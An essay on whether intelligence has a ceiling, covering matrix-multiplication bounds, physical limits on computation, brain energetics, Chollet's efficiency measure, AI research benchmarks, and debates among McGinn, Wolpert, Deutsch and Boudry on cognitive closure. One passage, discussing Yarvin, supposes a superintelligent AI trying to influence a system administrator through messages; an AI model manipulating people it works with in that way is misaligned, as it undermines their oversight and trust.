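In mathematics, a ceiling can be the least amount of work a task requires. A square matrix is a table of numbers with *n* rows and *n* columns. Multiplying two of them by the school method takes *n*³ multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A large matrix can be treated as a 2-by-2 matrix of smaller ones, so the saving repeats each time the size is halved. A matrix with 1,024 rows can be halved ten times, and using Strassen's method at every step reduces the number of multiplications from 8^10, or about 1.07 billion, to 7^10, or about 282 million.

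Strassen's count grows as *n*^2.81. The lowest power that any method can approach is called the *exponent* of matrix multiplication, and by 2024 mathematicians had shown that it is at most about 2.371. It can't be less than 2, because any method has to produce all *n*² entries of the answer. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) attributed opinions on the question to a sense of how the world should be.

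The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, or 2.25. Maier (2026) describes the two AI-generated proofs behind this result, which OpenAI released less than two months apart, in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The first, in October, showed that methods can get as close to 9/4 as we like, and Shpilka (2026) explains how in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. The second, in November, showed that no method can do better. OpenAI formalised the value of the exponent in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

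The November proof starts from the assumption that some method beats 9/4. Anyone with that method could repeatedly compress a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. But OpenAI proved separately that these networks can be compressed only so far, and enough rounds of compression would pass that limit, so no method can beat 9/4.

The proof also shows that multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of any size takes at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For tables with 1,024 rows, the minimum is about three million. It applies to any agent, however intelligent, including AIXI, the theoretical peak of universal intelligence.

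For years before 2026, the known exponent stayed near 2.37 and improved only in tiny steps, but the limit was neither 2.37 nor the 2 that researchers had hoped for. Slow progress is poor evidence of a limit, since people may have run out of ideas. Even a proven limit may apply only to one type of argument. Between OpenAI's two results, Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam proved that the type of argument behind the first could never get below 9/4, but their proof left open whether a different type could.

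The limit also applies only to the task of finding the exact product of any two tables. An agent that notices its tables are mostly zeros can skip most of the work. Maier points out that some graph problems that people now solve by matrix multiplication may have faster solutions without it. Recognising that a task is the wrong one is also part of intelligence, and theorems about the task don't limit that ability.

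### How much a kilogram can compute

Physics limits how many steps a machine can take, whatever the task. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information gives off at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, runs on about 700 watts and does about 10^15 operations a second. The energy it uses for each operation could erase 240 million bits at Landauer's limit. A colder machine has a lower limit, and one that never erased anything could in principle avoid it.

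Mass also limits how fast a computer can run. In quantum mechanics, a system needs more energy to change its state faster, and a kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10^16 joules, by *E* = *mc*². In the 1960s, Hans Bremermann divided this energy by Planck's constant and concluded that a kilogram can process at most about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second. In 2000, Seth Lloyd used a sharper theorem and got 5.4 × 10^50 steps per second for his "ultimate laptop", which would convert all its mass to energy and run at hundreds of millions of degrees. Memory has a limit too. Jacob Bekenstein showed in 1981 that the most information an object can hold is proportional to its energy times its radius. Something with the mass and size of a human brain can hold at most about 2.5 × 10^42 bits.

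These limits leave room for some games and not for others. The table assumes that Lloyd's laptop deals with one position per step.

| Game | Legal positions | Time for Lloyd's laptop to go through them all |
|---|---|---|
| tic-tac-toe | 5,478 | 10^−47 seconds |
| checkers | 5 × 10^20 | 10^−30 seconds |
| chess | 5 × 10^44 | a millionth of a second |
| Go | 2 × 10^170 | 10^112 years |

Memory is the harder problem for chess. Lloyd's one-litre laptop stores about 10^31 bits, so recording a result for every chess position would take a machine with the mass of a mountain. A perfect chess player may therefore be buildable, as Hutter suspected.

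Lloyd estimates that the universe can have performed at most about 10^120 steps since it began, which is too few to go through every position in Go. This doesn't rule out a perfect Go player. Schaeffer's team solved checkers by looking at a tiny share of its positions, and nobody has proved that every possible shortcut for Go would take more than 10^120 steps.

Signals also take longer to cross a larger computer, as *Universal Limits on Intelligence* points out, because no signal travels faster than light. Light crosses a computer the size of a brain in half a nanosecond and one the size of the Earth in about 42 milliseconds. A signal could therefore make only about twelve round trips a second between the two sides of a planet-sized mind.

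### The price of a bigger brain

Brains face energy constraints long before they reach these limits. The human brain is 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of the calories the body burns at rest, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*. Communication takes 80% of the energy used in the cortex, and a larger brain has longer connections. Axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, conduct faster when they are thicker, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and speeds up the signal by only about 40%. By that rule, doubling the signal's speed takes an axon four times as wide, which uses four times as much energy.

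Larger brains partly avoid this problem by dividing into specialised regions with few long connections between them. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi thinks these divisions, which biologists used to see as a mark of intelligence, mostly make up for the difficulty of keeping a big brain connected. This would help explain why a cow is no cleverer than a mouse.

Primates have an advantage because most of their neurons stay small as the brain grows. A human brain fits about 100 billion neurons into 1.4 kilograms, while a rodent brain with as many would weigh 45 kilograms. But neurons can't keep shrinking. They send signals along axons by opening tiny valves called ion channels, and heat opens some of these at random. A thick axon has enough channels to offset the random openings. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his colleagues calculated that axons become too noisy to work at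 a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already send about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than 100.

Laughlin doubts that this is a hard limit like the speed of light. He expects diminishing returns from further investment in the brain instead. In either case, the obstacle comes from neurons. Evolution can only modify the parts animals already have, while engineers can choose a different material, so brains could be near their peak without machines being near theirs.

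### Faster machines and better methods

A limit on computation does not by itself establish a limit on intelligence. Lloyd's ultimate laptop, for example, would play tic-tac-toe no better than a child who has learned to play without mistakes. Hutter argues more generally that once agents reach the upper limit of intelligence, as with optimal play in chess, they can differ only in speed and in the information they have.

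Below the limit, a better method can make up for a slower machine. For tables with about a million rows, *n*^(9/4) is roughly 30,000 times smaller than *n*³. If the two methods have similar overheads, a computer using the better one can match a computer 30,000 times faster that uses the school method. To turn a limit on steps into a limit on achievement, we would have to know the best possible method for each task. We now know how the number of steps grows for multiplying matrices, but nobody has proved anything similar for curing a disease or running a company.

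Hutter notes that many AI algorithms improve with more computation but level off below the best possible result on realistic problems.

Physics probably sets some ceiling on the intelligence of agents that can be built, but the physical limits are too distant for us to judge from them whether humans are near it. Hutter cites estimates that the brain performs 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second, at least 34 orders of magnitude below Lloyd's limit for a kilogram of matter. Anyone who thinks humans are near the ceiling has to argue that most of that extra computation would be of little use.

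### Chollet's ball

The AI researcher François Chollet has argued for something like this. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Roughly, a learner scores higher the further it can go beyond what it has already encountered, and lower the more built-in knowledge and experience it needs to do so.

In a later post, which Towell quotes and criticises in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet concludes from this that it is a mistake to imagine intelligence as a quantity like height, with future machines at an IQ of 10,000. "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound," he writes. He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder rather than building a taller tower, because once the ball is nearly round, more work changes little. He says machines will be faster than people and remember more, but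 he thinks people can get most of these advantages from tools.

A guessing game shows why such a ratio has a bound. Someone picks one of a million rules, and a learner has to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Even the best question can't be sure to rule out more than half of the remaining rules, so nobody can guarantee success with fewer than 20 questions. A learner who needs 25 has a ratio of 80%, and greater intelligence could save her at most five questions. A learner who needs 200 has a ratio of 10%. Both face the same bound, so we can't infer which of them humans resemble just from knowing that it exists.

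Rankings also depend on what we count. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, discusses what "efficiency" means in that definition and whether it refers to the few examples that people need to grasp a concept. A program that needed half as many examples as a person but a thousand times the energy would rank above the person if we counted examples and far below if we counted energy.

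Towell takes Chollet to mean that humans are already close to the bound, and cites the ARC puzzles, which Chollet designed to test how well someone copes with unfamiliar problems. People score about 85%, and Towell describes AI systems as well behind despite having far more data. But OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% on the original version of ARC in December 2024, using an enormous amount of computation per puzzle. Even the earlier human lead only showed that people did better than other learners, not how close they were to the bound, just as beating everyone in a chess club doesn't show that a player is nearly perfect.

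Towell accepts that there is a bound and that humans are close to it on the kinds of problems our ancestors faced. But the no-free-lunch theorem means that no learner is best on every kind of problem, so humans may be close to the bound only on the kinds they evolved to solve.

Towell's other objection concerns working memory. People can keep only about seven things in mind at once, and he argues that a notebook doesn't help, because it stores more items without letting anyone see how 500 of them affect each other. He gives the example of protein folding, in which a protein's shape depends on how hundreds or thousands of its parts interact. Biologists with supercomputers struggled for decades to predict these shapes before DeepMind's AlphaFold succeeded.

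AlphaFold is a weaker example than Towell thinks. Computers also work in small steps, and a person with enough paper could carry out AlphaFold's calculations one at a time. A billion multiplications at one per second would take 32 years, but that is a difference in speed, which Chollet treats as separate from intelligence. AlphaFold also learned from more than 100,000 known protein structures, so it is a poor example of learning a lot from little data. Towell's point is stronger for discovery, because someone who can follow every step of a method may still be unable to discover it if that requires seeing many connections at once.

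Hutter sees no good argument that humans are near even the biological limit of intelligence. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, which are more intelligent than worms, and he finds it plausible that the series continues. He also takes the opposite view seriously, because behaviour once called irrational has sometimes turned out to be rational given the right goal, so we may be better at reaching our goals than we seem.

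Even if an agent is nearly perfect, its remaining flaws may matter. Hutter's point that a tiny lead can decide a contest applies to any long project in which every step has to succeed. If a project has 1,000 steps, an agent that gets each one right 99% of the time completes about one project in 23,000, while an agent that gets each one right 99.9% of the time completes more than a third.

### The Emperor of China's nose

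In *The diminishing returns of intelligence*, the blogger Curtis Yarvin thinks the benefits of intelligence level off and the smartest people alive are already close to the top of the curve. He grants that infinite intelligence would be much more useful than theirs, but he thinks it wouldn't bring anything like magical powers, so he sees no reason to fear AI.

"Diminishing returns" means that each extra unit of intelligence brings less than the one before, so the claim needs a scale for intelligence and another for what it brings. In the project with 1,000 steps, raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% looks like a small return if we count successful steps, but a gain of more than 8,000-fold if we count completed projects. Yarvin doesn't give a scale, but he gives two reasons that we can assess without one.

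One limit on a superintelligent AI that wants to influence people is that it can send them only messages they will understand and take seriously. A system administrator ignores anything that looks weird, so his psychology, not the AI's, limits what the AI can make him do. But a limited set of options can still leave a lot of room for skill. A chess grandmaster has the same few dozen legal moves as a beginner in the same position, and wins by choosing better ones.

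Yarvin's second reason is ignorance. He borrows the physicist Richard Feynman's example of estimating the length of the Emperor of China's nose without having seen it. A brilliant AI might study the Emperor's DNA and portraits of his relatives and make a better guess than any human could, but the Emperor's doctor would always get a more accurate answer by measuring the nose with calipers.

Missing information limits even perfect reasoners. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise make the forecast useful for about 20 days longer, and a forecaster who can't get those measurements can't work them out by reasoning. *Universal Limits on Intelligence* adds that much of history, turbulence and ecology may have no description shorter than a list of the facts, in which case there is no formula to find.

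But an intelligent agent can often do something about its ignorance, such as asking the doctor. Yarvin also claims that relatively few patterns are left to find above the level of a very smart human, but the events of 2026 count against this. Experts had looked for faster ways to multiply matrices for more than 50 years, and an AI system found one they had missed. A reader of Yarvin's essay makes the same point by noting that humanity went thousands of years without the logarithm, which required no new measurements to discover.

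### Getting more from each experiment

If intelligence helps in deciding what to measure, we can test how well people do it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts on eight open-ended tasks from AI research. The tested model designs an experiment, a separate, fixed AI system writes the code and reports the result, and the tested model then decides what to try next. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time. The human standard for each task was the best attempt by an expert, with 24 experts recruited in total and at least two per task.

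A researcher who reaches the expert's score with half the computing time counts as twice as efficient. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts' best attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and it cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt.

This is the kind of conversion ratio Chollet has in mind, with computing time as the input. Opus 5.5 can't have exceeded the highest possible ratio on these tasks, so the experts' best attempts reached at most 1/2.3 of it, or 43%. The confidence interval puts this upper bound between 23% and 87%. On the central estimate, the experts were well short of the highest possible ratio, at least for designing experiments in AI research.

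Chollet could answer that the comparison leaves out most of the input. His ratio also counts a learner's prior knowledge and experience, and a language model has read far more text in training than any expert could in a lifetime. If that text counts, humans may still be ahead. The human standard was also modest. With 24 experts for eight tasks, only a few people attempted each one, and other researchers might have beaten their best attempt.

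The size of the improvement again depends on the scale. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The models' final scores showed no such acceleration, with a doubling time of 14.6 months. Both trends can be real, because if a score rises by one point whenever computing time doubles, a researcher who is twice as efficient finishes only one point ahead.

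TasteVal also gives the researcher a problem to work on, and choosing a good problem is a separate skill. The AI company Anthropic tested models on something closer to that skill, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimated that human researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time. The best model it tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

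On a fixed set of tasks, the efficiency ratio can't keep doubling. Suppose the expert used all 40 hours and the shortest useful experiment takes one hour. A researcher who got everything right on the first try would be 40 times as efficient as the expert, and nobody could do better. Starting from 2.3 and doubling every three months, models would reach that limit in about a year. After that, even a far more intelligent model would have the same ratio, and only harder tasks could show the difference.

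## Whether some thoughts are closed to some minds

A slow agent that wastes its experiments may still find the right answer eventually. But some truths may be impossible for a mind to reach, however long it works, because it can't form the concepts they require. A dog that lived for a million years would presumably still not understand prime numbers. If humans are in the same position with other truths, another mind could surpass us in a way that extra time would not make up for.

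In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn defines *cognitive closure*. A type of mind is closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to grasping that property or understanding that theory. Closure is relative to the kind of mind, so a monkey may grasp what a rat cannot, and a human may grasp what a monkey cannot. A property can be real even if some minds are closed to it. For example, monkeys' bodies contain electrons, though monkeys presumably can't form the concept of an electron.

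McGinn imagines a mind that works as the philosopher David Hume thought human minds do, with every idea copied from something perceived. Such a mind could never form the concept of an atom, because it has never perceived one. It could still notice that water boils and wonder why. It would be puzzled forever by a question that has an ordinary answer, so being able to ask a question doesn't guarantee being able to answer it.

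He thinks humans are in this position with consciousness. Some natural property of the brain must explain why brain activity produces experience, but we can't find it by introspection, and he doubts that we can form a concept of it at all. One of his arguments is that a full theory of how brains produce experience would also explain what echolocation feels like to a bat. We can't conceive of that feeling, and he argues that we couldn't understand the theory without grasping the feeling. This last step is open to doubt, because a woman born blind can learn how eyes and brains process colour, and it isn't obvious which part of the explanation she is missing.

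In his 2025 essay, McGinn adds that we could not work out what it is like to be a bat through any amount of clever thinking, though we would know if we had the bat's experiences. A bat doesn't need great intelligence to know what echolocation feels like, so a mind can be closed to something without being less intelligent than a mind that is open to it.

### From dogs to humans

The usual argument that humans can't grasp some truths is an analogy with other animals. Every other species is unable to grasp many truths that we know. Humans are animals too, with brains that evolved to solve practical problems, so there are probably truths that we can't grasp either.

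Critics call the people who argue this way *mysterians*. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) describes several versions of the argument. The linguist Noam Chomsky regards human cognitive limits as a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argues that any finite mind has some built-in structure, which must make some thoughts unavailable to it. His argument doesn't rely on evolution.

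*What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (Wolpert, 2022) gives the fullest recent version. In a magazine version of the paper that the Santa Fe Institute quotes, Wolpert suspects that his dog cannot imagine that the can holding its food comes from processed rocks, and he asks what we might be missing in the same way.

One of his arguments is statistical. All the other species that have ever lived, perhaps billions, lack the abilities needed to understand physical reality fully, and ours is the only unknown case. By a rule of the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, something that has held in all of *n* cases has a (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of holding in the next. With a billion species, the chance that humans have the abilities the others lack is about one in a billion.

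Wolpert admits this argument is crude, and it proves too much. No other species writes books or proves theorems, so the same calculation gives humans a one-in-a-billion chance of doing either. We already know our species is unusual in the abilities that matter here, so we can't treat it as the next random draw.

His better argument is that because brains use so much energy, natural selection should have left our ancestors with barely enough intelligence for life on the savanna. If a complete science requires some ability that never helped anyone survive, we should expect not to have it. By this reasoning, though, we shouldn't understand particle physics either, since understanding it never helped our ancestors survive.

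Wolpert explains our success by a feedback loop. Humans had hands as well as brains, so they could make tools for thinking, such as writing, and these helped them make better tools. But he doubts that the loop has given us any wholly new kind of mental ability, rather than more of the old ones. He thinks the gap between ancient hunters and modern physicists may be tiny compared with what lies beyond both, even though it looks enormous to us.

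### Whether mathematics is narrow

Wolpert sees language and mathematics as evidence of how narrow human thought may be, though people usually cite them as evidence of its power. Every mathematical statement, such as "1 + 1 = 2", is a finite string of symbols from a finite set, and a proof is a finite list of such strings. Human speech has the same form, and our ancestors developed it for purposes like telling stories around a campfire.

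It may be a lucky coincidence that our form of language can describe all of reality, or we may be unable to conceive of the parts it can't describe. Wolpert imagines an ant that can describe the world only in scent trails. The ant might also think it was lucky that scent trails could describe everything.

Any one language has only as many finite strings as there are counting numbers, and Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than that, so most real numbers have no description in that language. But this limit would apply equally to an alien who wrote in finite strings, and we can state it without difficulty.

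Wolpert is interested in limits that we couldn't state. We can ask how many cells a particular dinosaur had, though nobody will ever know the answer. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, can't conceive of a question at all. Wolpert asks whether understanding reality might require some mental tool, as basic as the question, that we will never be able to imagine.

By definition, nobody can give an example of such a tool, so the case for it depends on the analogy with simpler creatures. But a paramecium presumably has no concepts at all, so its limits are weak evidence about the limits of a creature that has thousands of concepts and can combine them. Wolpert also concedes that his essay, as a finite string of symbols, may be incomplete by its own argument.

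Another of his arguments relies on proven mathematical results. Kurt Gödel showed that if a computer can list the axioms of a consistent system that includes basic arithmetic, some true statement cannot be proved in that system. We can add that statement as a new axiom, but then another true statement cannot be proved in the stronger system, and so on without end.

Arithmetic has no final list of axioms that would let a reasoner prove every truth about numbers, which is a problem for McGinn's upper limit on intelligence. He bases it on the limits of reality, since nobody can understand more than everything, and logic is one of his examples, because "there is only so much logic to know". That is plausible for the elementary rules. If it is raining, and rain makes the street wet, nobody can be a billion times better than we are at concluding that the street is wet.

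His guess that humans are nine tenths of the way to the limit is also hard to reconcile with cognitive closure. He bases it on how much people have already learned. But we can't count the truths we can't conceive of, so we have no way of knowing that only a tenth remains.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, thinks people are *universal explainers*, able to understand anything that can be explained. The discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes the main passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he answers the astronomer Martin Rees. Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's.

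Deutsch replies that if our brains lack only speed or memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If no such aid would help, he argues, Rees must be claiming that the world is not explicable. Deutsch considers this claim an appeal to the supernatural, no better than the myth of Persephone.

But a claim that humans can't explain something is weaker than a claim that nobody can. Monkeys can't understand electrons, but electrons aren't supernatural, since humans can explain them. Rees's aliens might explain things to each other that they could never explain to us. Deutsch's position works better as advice to researchers, because people who decide that a problem is beyond human understanding may stop working on it, and they can't easily tell whether it was only difficult.

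Deutsch also has a more direct argument, which he gives partly to Patel, in *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview, and partly to Walker, in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. In steps, it is:

1. A universal computer can imitate any physical object, given the right program and enough time and memory.
2. Every brain is a physical object, so a universal computer could imitate any mind, including an alien's.
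3. Human brains are universal computers, apart from their limited speed and memory.
4. Tools can extend our speed and memory as far as anyone else's, so humans can run any program that any other mind can run.
5. Therefore humans can understand anything that any other mind can understand.

Deutsch argues that if aliens had a special brain part for concepts that we lack, it could only be another computer. An artificial device could therefore calculate the same signals and pass them to the rest of our brains.

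The first step relies on known physics. Wolpert discusses imaginary machines with an *oracle*, which instantly answers a question that no ordinary computer can settle in every case, such as whether a program will ever stop. A mind with an oracle could do things that no universal computer can. But Deutsch proved that a universal quantum computer can perform any computation that a physical object can, so if current physics is right, no physical mind could have an oracle.

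The weakest step is the last one, because running a program is different from understanding what it does.

### Seven minutes on a chip

Suppose an alien understands a theory that no human does. A woman called Petra has a program that imitates the alien's brain while it thinks about the theory, and as much paper as she needs. She carries out one step per second, so she needs 32 million years to do what an AI chip running at 10^15 steps per second does in one second. If the whole program takes the chip a little over seven minutes, it takes Petra about 14 billion years, the age of the universe.

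Deutsch accepts limits of this kind. His example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Some versions would take us longer than the age of the universe to solve. He regards these as only limits of speed, and Petra could get round them by using the chip.

Suppose Petra's slowness doesn't matter because she lives long enough to finish. She has followed every instruction correctly and filled a huge amount of paper with digits, and the last page contains the alien's conclusion. She may still have no idea what any of it was about.

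The same thing can happen in a calculation that takes a few seconds. A child who can subtract writes down 84 and 36 and keeps replacing the larger number with the difference between the two. She gets 48 and 36, then 12 and 36, then 12 and 24, then 12 and 12, and stops because the numbers are equal. She has found the largest number that divides both 84 and 36, without needing to know what division is. A teacher can explain this to her, but we don't know whether an explanation would help Petra.

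A reader of *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* makes a similar point with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. The man doesn't understand Chinese, but perhaps he and his rules together do. Petra and her paper might likewise together contain an alien mind that understands the theory, even though Petra doesn't.

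Deutsch doesn't think computing power is enough for understanding. He tells Walker that a universal computer mainly lacks knowledge, since it can run any program but comes with almost none. He also tells Patel that an ape could probably run a fully human mind if someone intricately rewired its neurons. He thinks this would be highly immoral, because it would create a person in a deficient brain.

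If he is right about apes, the first four steps apply to chimpanzee brains nearly as well as to ours, yet chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory. The difference must be in what their minds do, so the argument about hardware can't show that human minds have no limits. It also doesn't contradict McGinn, whose definition concerns minds, not brains. The rewired ape would have a new mind that understands quantum theory, but its original mind would still have been closed to the theory.

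Deutsch therefore also needs to claim that the human way of creating explanations is universal. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he observes that abilities such as explanation and consciousness seem to have arrived together in humans, in a single jump. He assumes only "tentatively" that there are no levels in between.

Deutsch gives Walker a better reason. In 1900, nobody would have guessed that uranium could help produce electricity. A machine of that time that could think about everything except uranium would never have invented nuclear power. In the same way, a mind that cannot think about some subject will eventually get stuck, even on problems that seem unrelated to that subject. If humans had such a blind spot, we should find some problems that we can state but never solve. McGinn would say that consciousness is one, but a problem whose answer is closed to us can look exactly like one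 that is merely hard.

Patel presses Deutsch on whether all people are universal explainers. He cites a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and asks whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch says that those without brain damage could, if they learned the culture that goes with it and wanted to enough. Patel replies that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQs, which suggests that brains matter more than choices. Deutsch suggests that some unmeasured feature of the twins might lead parents to treat them alike.

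These answers make the thesis hard to test, since a lack of interest or background can explain almost any failure to understand. Successes by animals don't count against it either. Patel describes a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping onto the handle, and suggests that cats have a limited form of creativity, which would mean that ours might be limited too. Deutsch attributes the cat's behavior to a very sophisticated program in its genes and says that real creativity involves things like telling a story.

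### Counting the corners of a tesseract

Boudry and his co-authors think mysterians confuse limits on *representational access* with limits on *imaginative understanding*. We have representational access to some part of reality if we can develop an accurate theory of it, and imaginative understanding if we grasp that theory intuitively.

Their example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube. Anyone can work out how many corners, edges and faces it has, even though nobody can picture it as easily as a cube. Moving a square through a third dimension makes a cube, and moving a cube through a fourth makes a tesseract. The cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces. The tesseract has one copy of each from the start of the move and another from the end. Each corner also traces out a new edge as it moves, and each edge traces out a new face. So the tesseract has 2 × 8 = 16 corners,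 2 × 12 + 8 = 32 edges and 2 × 6 + 12 = 24 faces.

Unlike Petra, someone who follows this calculation knows what the numbers refer to and could work out the parts of a five-dimensional cube in the same way. Such a person has representational access but little imaginative understanding. Physicists are in a similar position with quantum mechanics. Its predictions are extremely accurate, but Richard Feynman said that nobody understands it.

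This weakens McGinn's case about consciousness. He says the correct theory is inaccessible to us, but much of his evidence is how bewildered we feel when we think about minds and brains. Vlerick and Boudry had already made this objection in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*. People can be bewildered by a theory they use successfully. If closure means only that kind of bewilderment, we are already closed to the quantum world, yet physics has done well.

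Boudry and colleagues add that imaginative understanding can grow. The claims that the Earth moves and that solid objects are mostly empty space once seemed as absurd as quantum mechanics does now. Scientists use metaphors to make strange ideas familiar, and one metaphor can build on another. Newton explained how planets orbit the Sun by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountain, and Ernest Rutherford later compared the atom to the solar system. Physicists have since replaced Rutherford's model, but students still use it as a step towards better ones. Beginners in quantum mechanics can only trust the mathematics, while experts can often sense that an answer is wrong before calculating the right one.

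### Walls, swamps and thinking tools

Boudry and colleagues also distinguish hard limits from soft ones. McGinn's closure is a hard limit, where progress stops completely. They think science is more likely to meet a soft limit, where each step would take more effort than the one before but no step would be impossible.

They also distinguish a bare brain from one that has tools. Our eyes can't detect X-rays, but film can show them to us, so we don't consider X-rays closed to us. Nobody can model the climate in their head, but people can model it with computers. Other people are among our most important thinking tools. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists detected in 2012, but the scientific community as a whole does.

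To show how easily we might underestimate such tools, Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens note that humans evolved among slow, medium-sized objects in weak gravity, and conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time. Human brains have hardly changed since then, yet humans now understand curved space-time.

They suggest that other animals may be like adding machines, which can do only a few fixed things, while humans are like universal computers. We can combine our tools in new ways without limit, and nobody knows what tools people will invent. They therefore think the burden of proof is on the mysterians, who must show that no possible combination of tools could bring us closer to solving a problem they say is closed to humans. McGinn would also have to know a good deal about consciousness to be sure that our minds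 are unsuited to understanding it.

A mysterian can answer that we could combine tools forever and still not reach everything. If we start with the number 2 and can only add numbers we already have, we can make new numbers forever but never an odd one. Wolpert suspects that human tools are like this, extending the abilities we started with but never adding a new kind. The history of science can't easily refute him, because it records the problems that people managed to state and solve, and a truth that nobody could conceive of would not appear in it, even as a failure.

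The aliens' mistake is some evidence against him, since from outside, curved space-time must have looked like a new kind of idea. He could reply that it was a new combination of old ones, such as distance, number and shape. To decide between these descriptions, we would need a way to tell a new kind of ability from a new use of an old one, and neither side provides one.

The demand for proof is fairer to McGinn than to Wolpert. McGinn names a particular problem and says that humans will never solve it, so he ought to explain why no tool could help. Wolpert claims only that there are probably some truths we can't conceive of, so he doesn't have to say which, and a single one would prove him right. Boudry and colleagues allow for this possibility, calling it premature but not absurd to think that humans may never have a full theory of some parts of reality.

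### Kinds, degrees and a threshold

If some truths are closed to some minds, minds can differ in kind. We could then rank them by dominance, using truths instead of tasks, so that one mind ranks above another if it can grasp every truth the other can and at least one more. This ranking needs no scale, but it leaves some minds unranked. For example, neither a human nor a bat would rank above the other, because we don't know what echolocation feels like and the bat doesn't know about electrons.

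Rees gives another reason to expect gaps in such a ranking. In Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?*, he suggests that brains and machines may never know everything about themselves. Each of two minds might then understand the other completely but itself only in part. Even if Fodor is right that every finite mind is closed to something, there could still be several that no other mind surpasses.

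If Boudry and colleagues are right that the limits are soft, minds differ mostly in degree. A theory might take one civilisation a day and another a thousand years. We could compare those times for any particular theory, but combining them into one measure of intelligence would again require weights.

On Deutsch's view, a mind crosses a threshold when it can create explanations, and all minds above the threshold can understand the same things. Humans are above it, as are any aliens or future AIs that can create explanations, and chimpanzees are below it. Intelligence would then have a peak that all minds above the threshold share, just as tic-tac-toe players who follow different perfect strategies are equally good.

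Minds that can think the same thoughts could still be very unequal in practice. A mind that thought a million times faster than ours could do in a year what would take us a million years. Deutsch says we could use the same technology to speed up our own thinking. That may be true, but we would have to get the technology first, and the faster mind could keep working in the meantime.

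## Describing the gap between minds without a scale

When one mind can't keep up with another, we don't need a scale of intelligence to describe the comprehension gap between them. We can ask four yes-or-no questions about two minds, A and B, and a domain such as chess or algebra:

1. Can A predict B's choices?
2. Can A check B's answers?
3. Can A follow B's reasons once somebody explains them?
4. Could A have found B's answers alone?

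Checking another mind's work, following its explanations and predicting its actions are separate abilities, and a mind can have almost any combination of them. In 1903, the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He said finding these factors had taken him three years of Sundays, but anyone who knows long multiplication can check them in an afternoon. A patient may follow a doctor's explanation that a shadow on a scan is an old scar without being able to check it. A child with a copy of a chess engine can predict another copy's moves by running hers with the same settings, even if she doesn't know the rules of chess.

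The answers also depend on the domain. A customs officer relies on her dog to find heroin in a closed suitcase because she can't smell it herself. The dog can't explain how it does this, but she can check whether it is right by opening the case. Nobody concludes from the dog's better sense of smell that it is more intelligent than she is.

### Foreseeing the winner but not the moves

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge planned a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and once tried to write a similar one. LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes the start of his editor John Campbell's rejection letter: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't work out what a character much cleverer than themselves would think of.

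LessWrong's *Vinge's Principle* states as a general rule that in domains too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. If you always knew where Deep Blue would move, you could make the same moves and play at least as well as it does. The rule doesn't apply to tic-tac-toe, where a child may already know the best move.

This argument rules out a weaker player predicting every move a stronger player makes, but the weaker player may still predict most of them. When Deep Blue loses a queen in an exchange, even a beginner can usually see that it will take the opponent's queen in return. Being hard to predict also doesn't show that a player is stronger, since Garry Kasparov can't predict a beginner's blunders.

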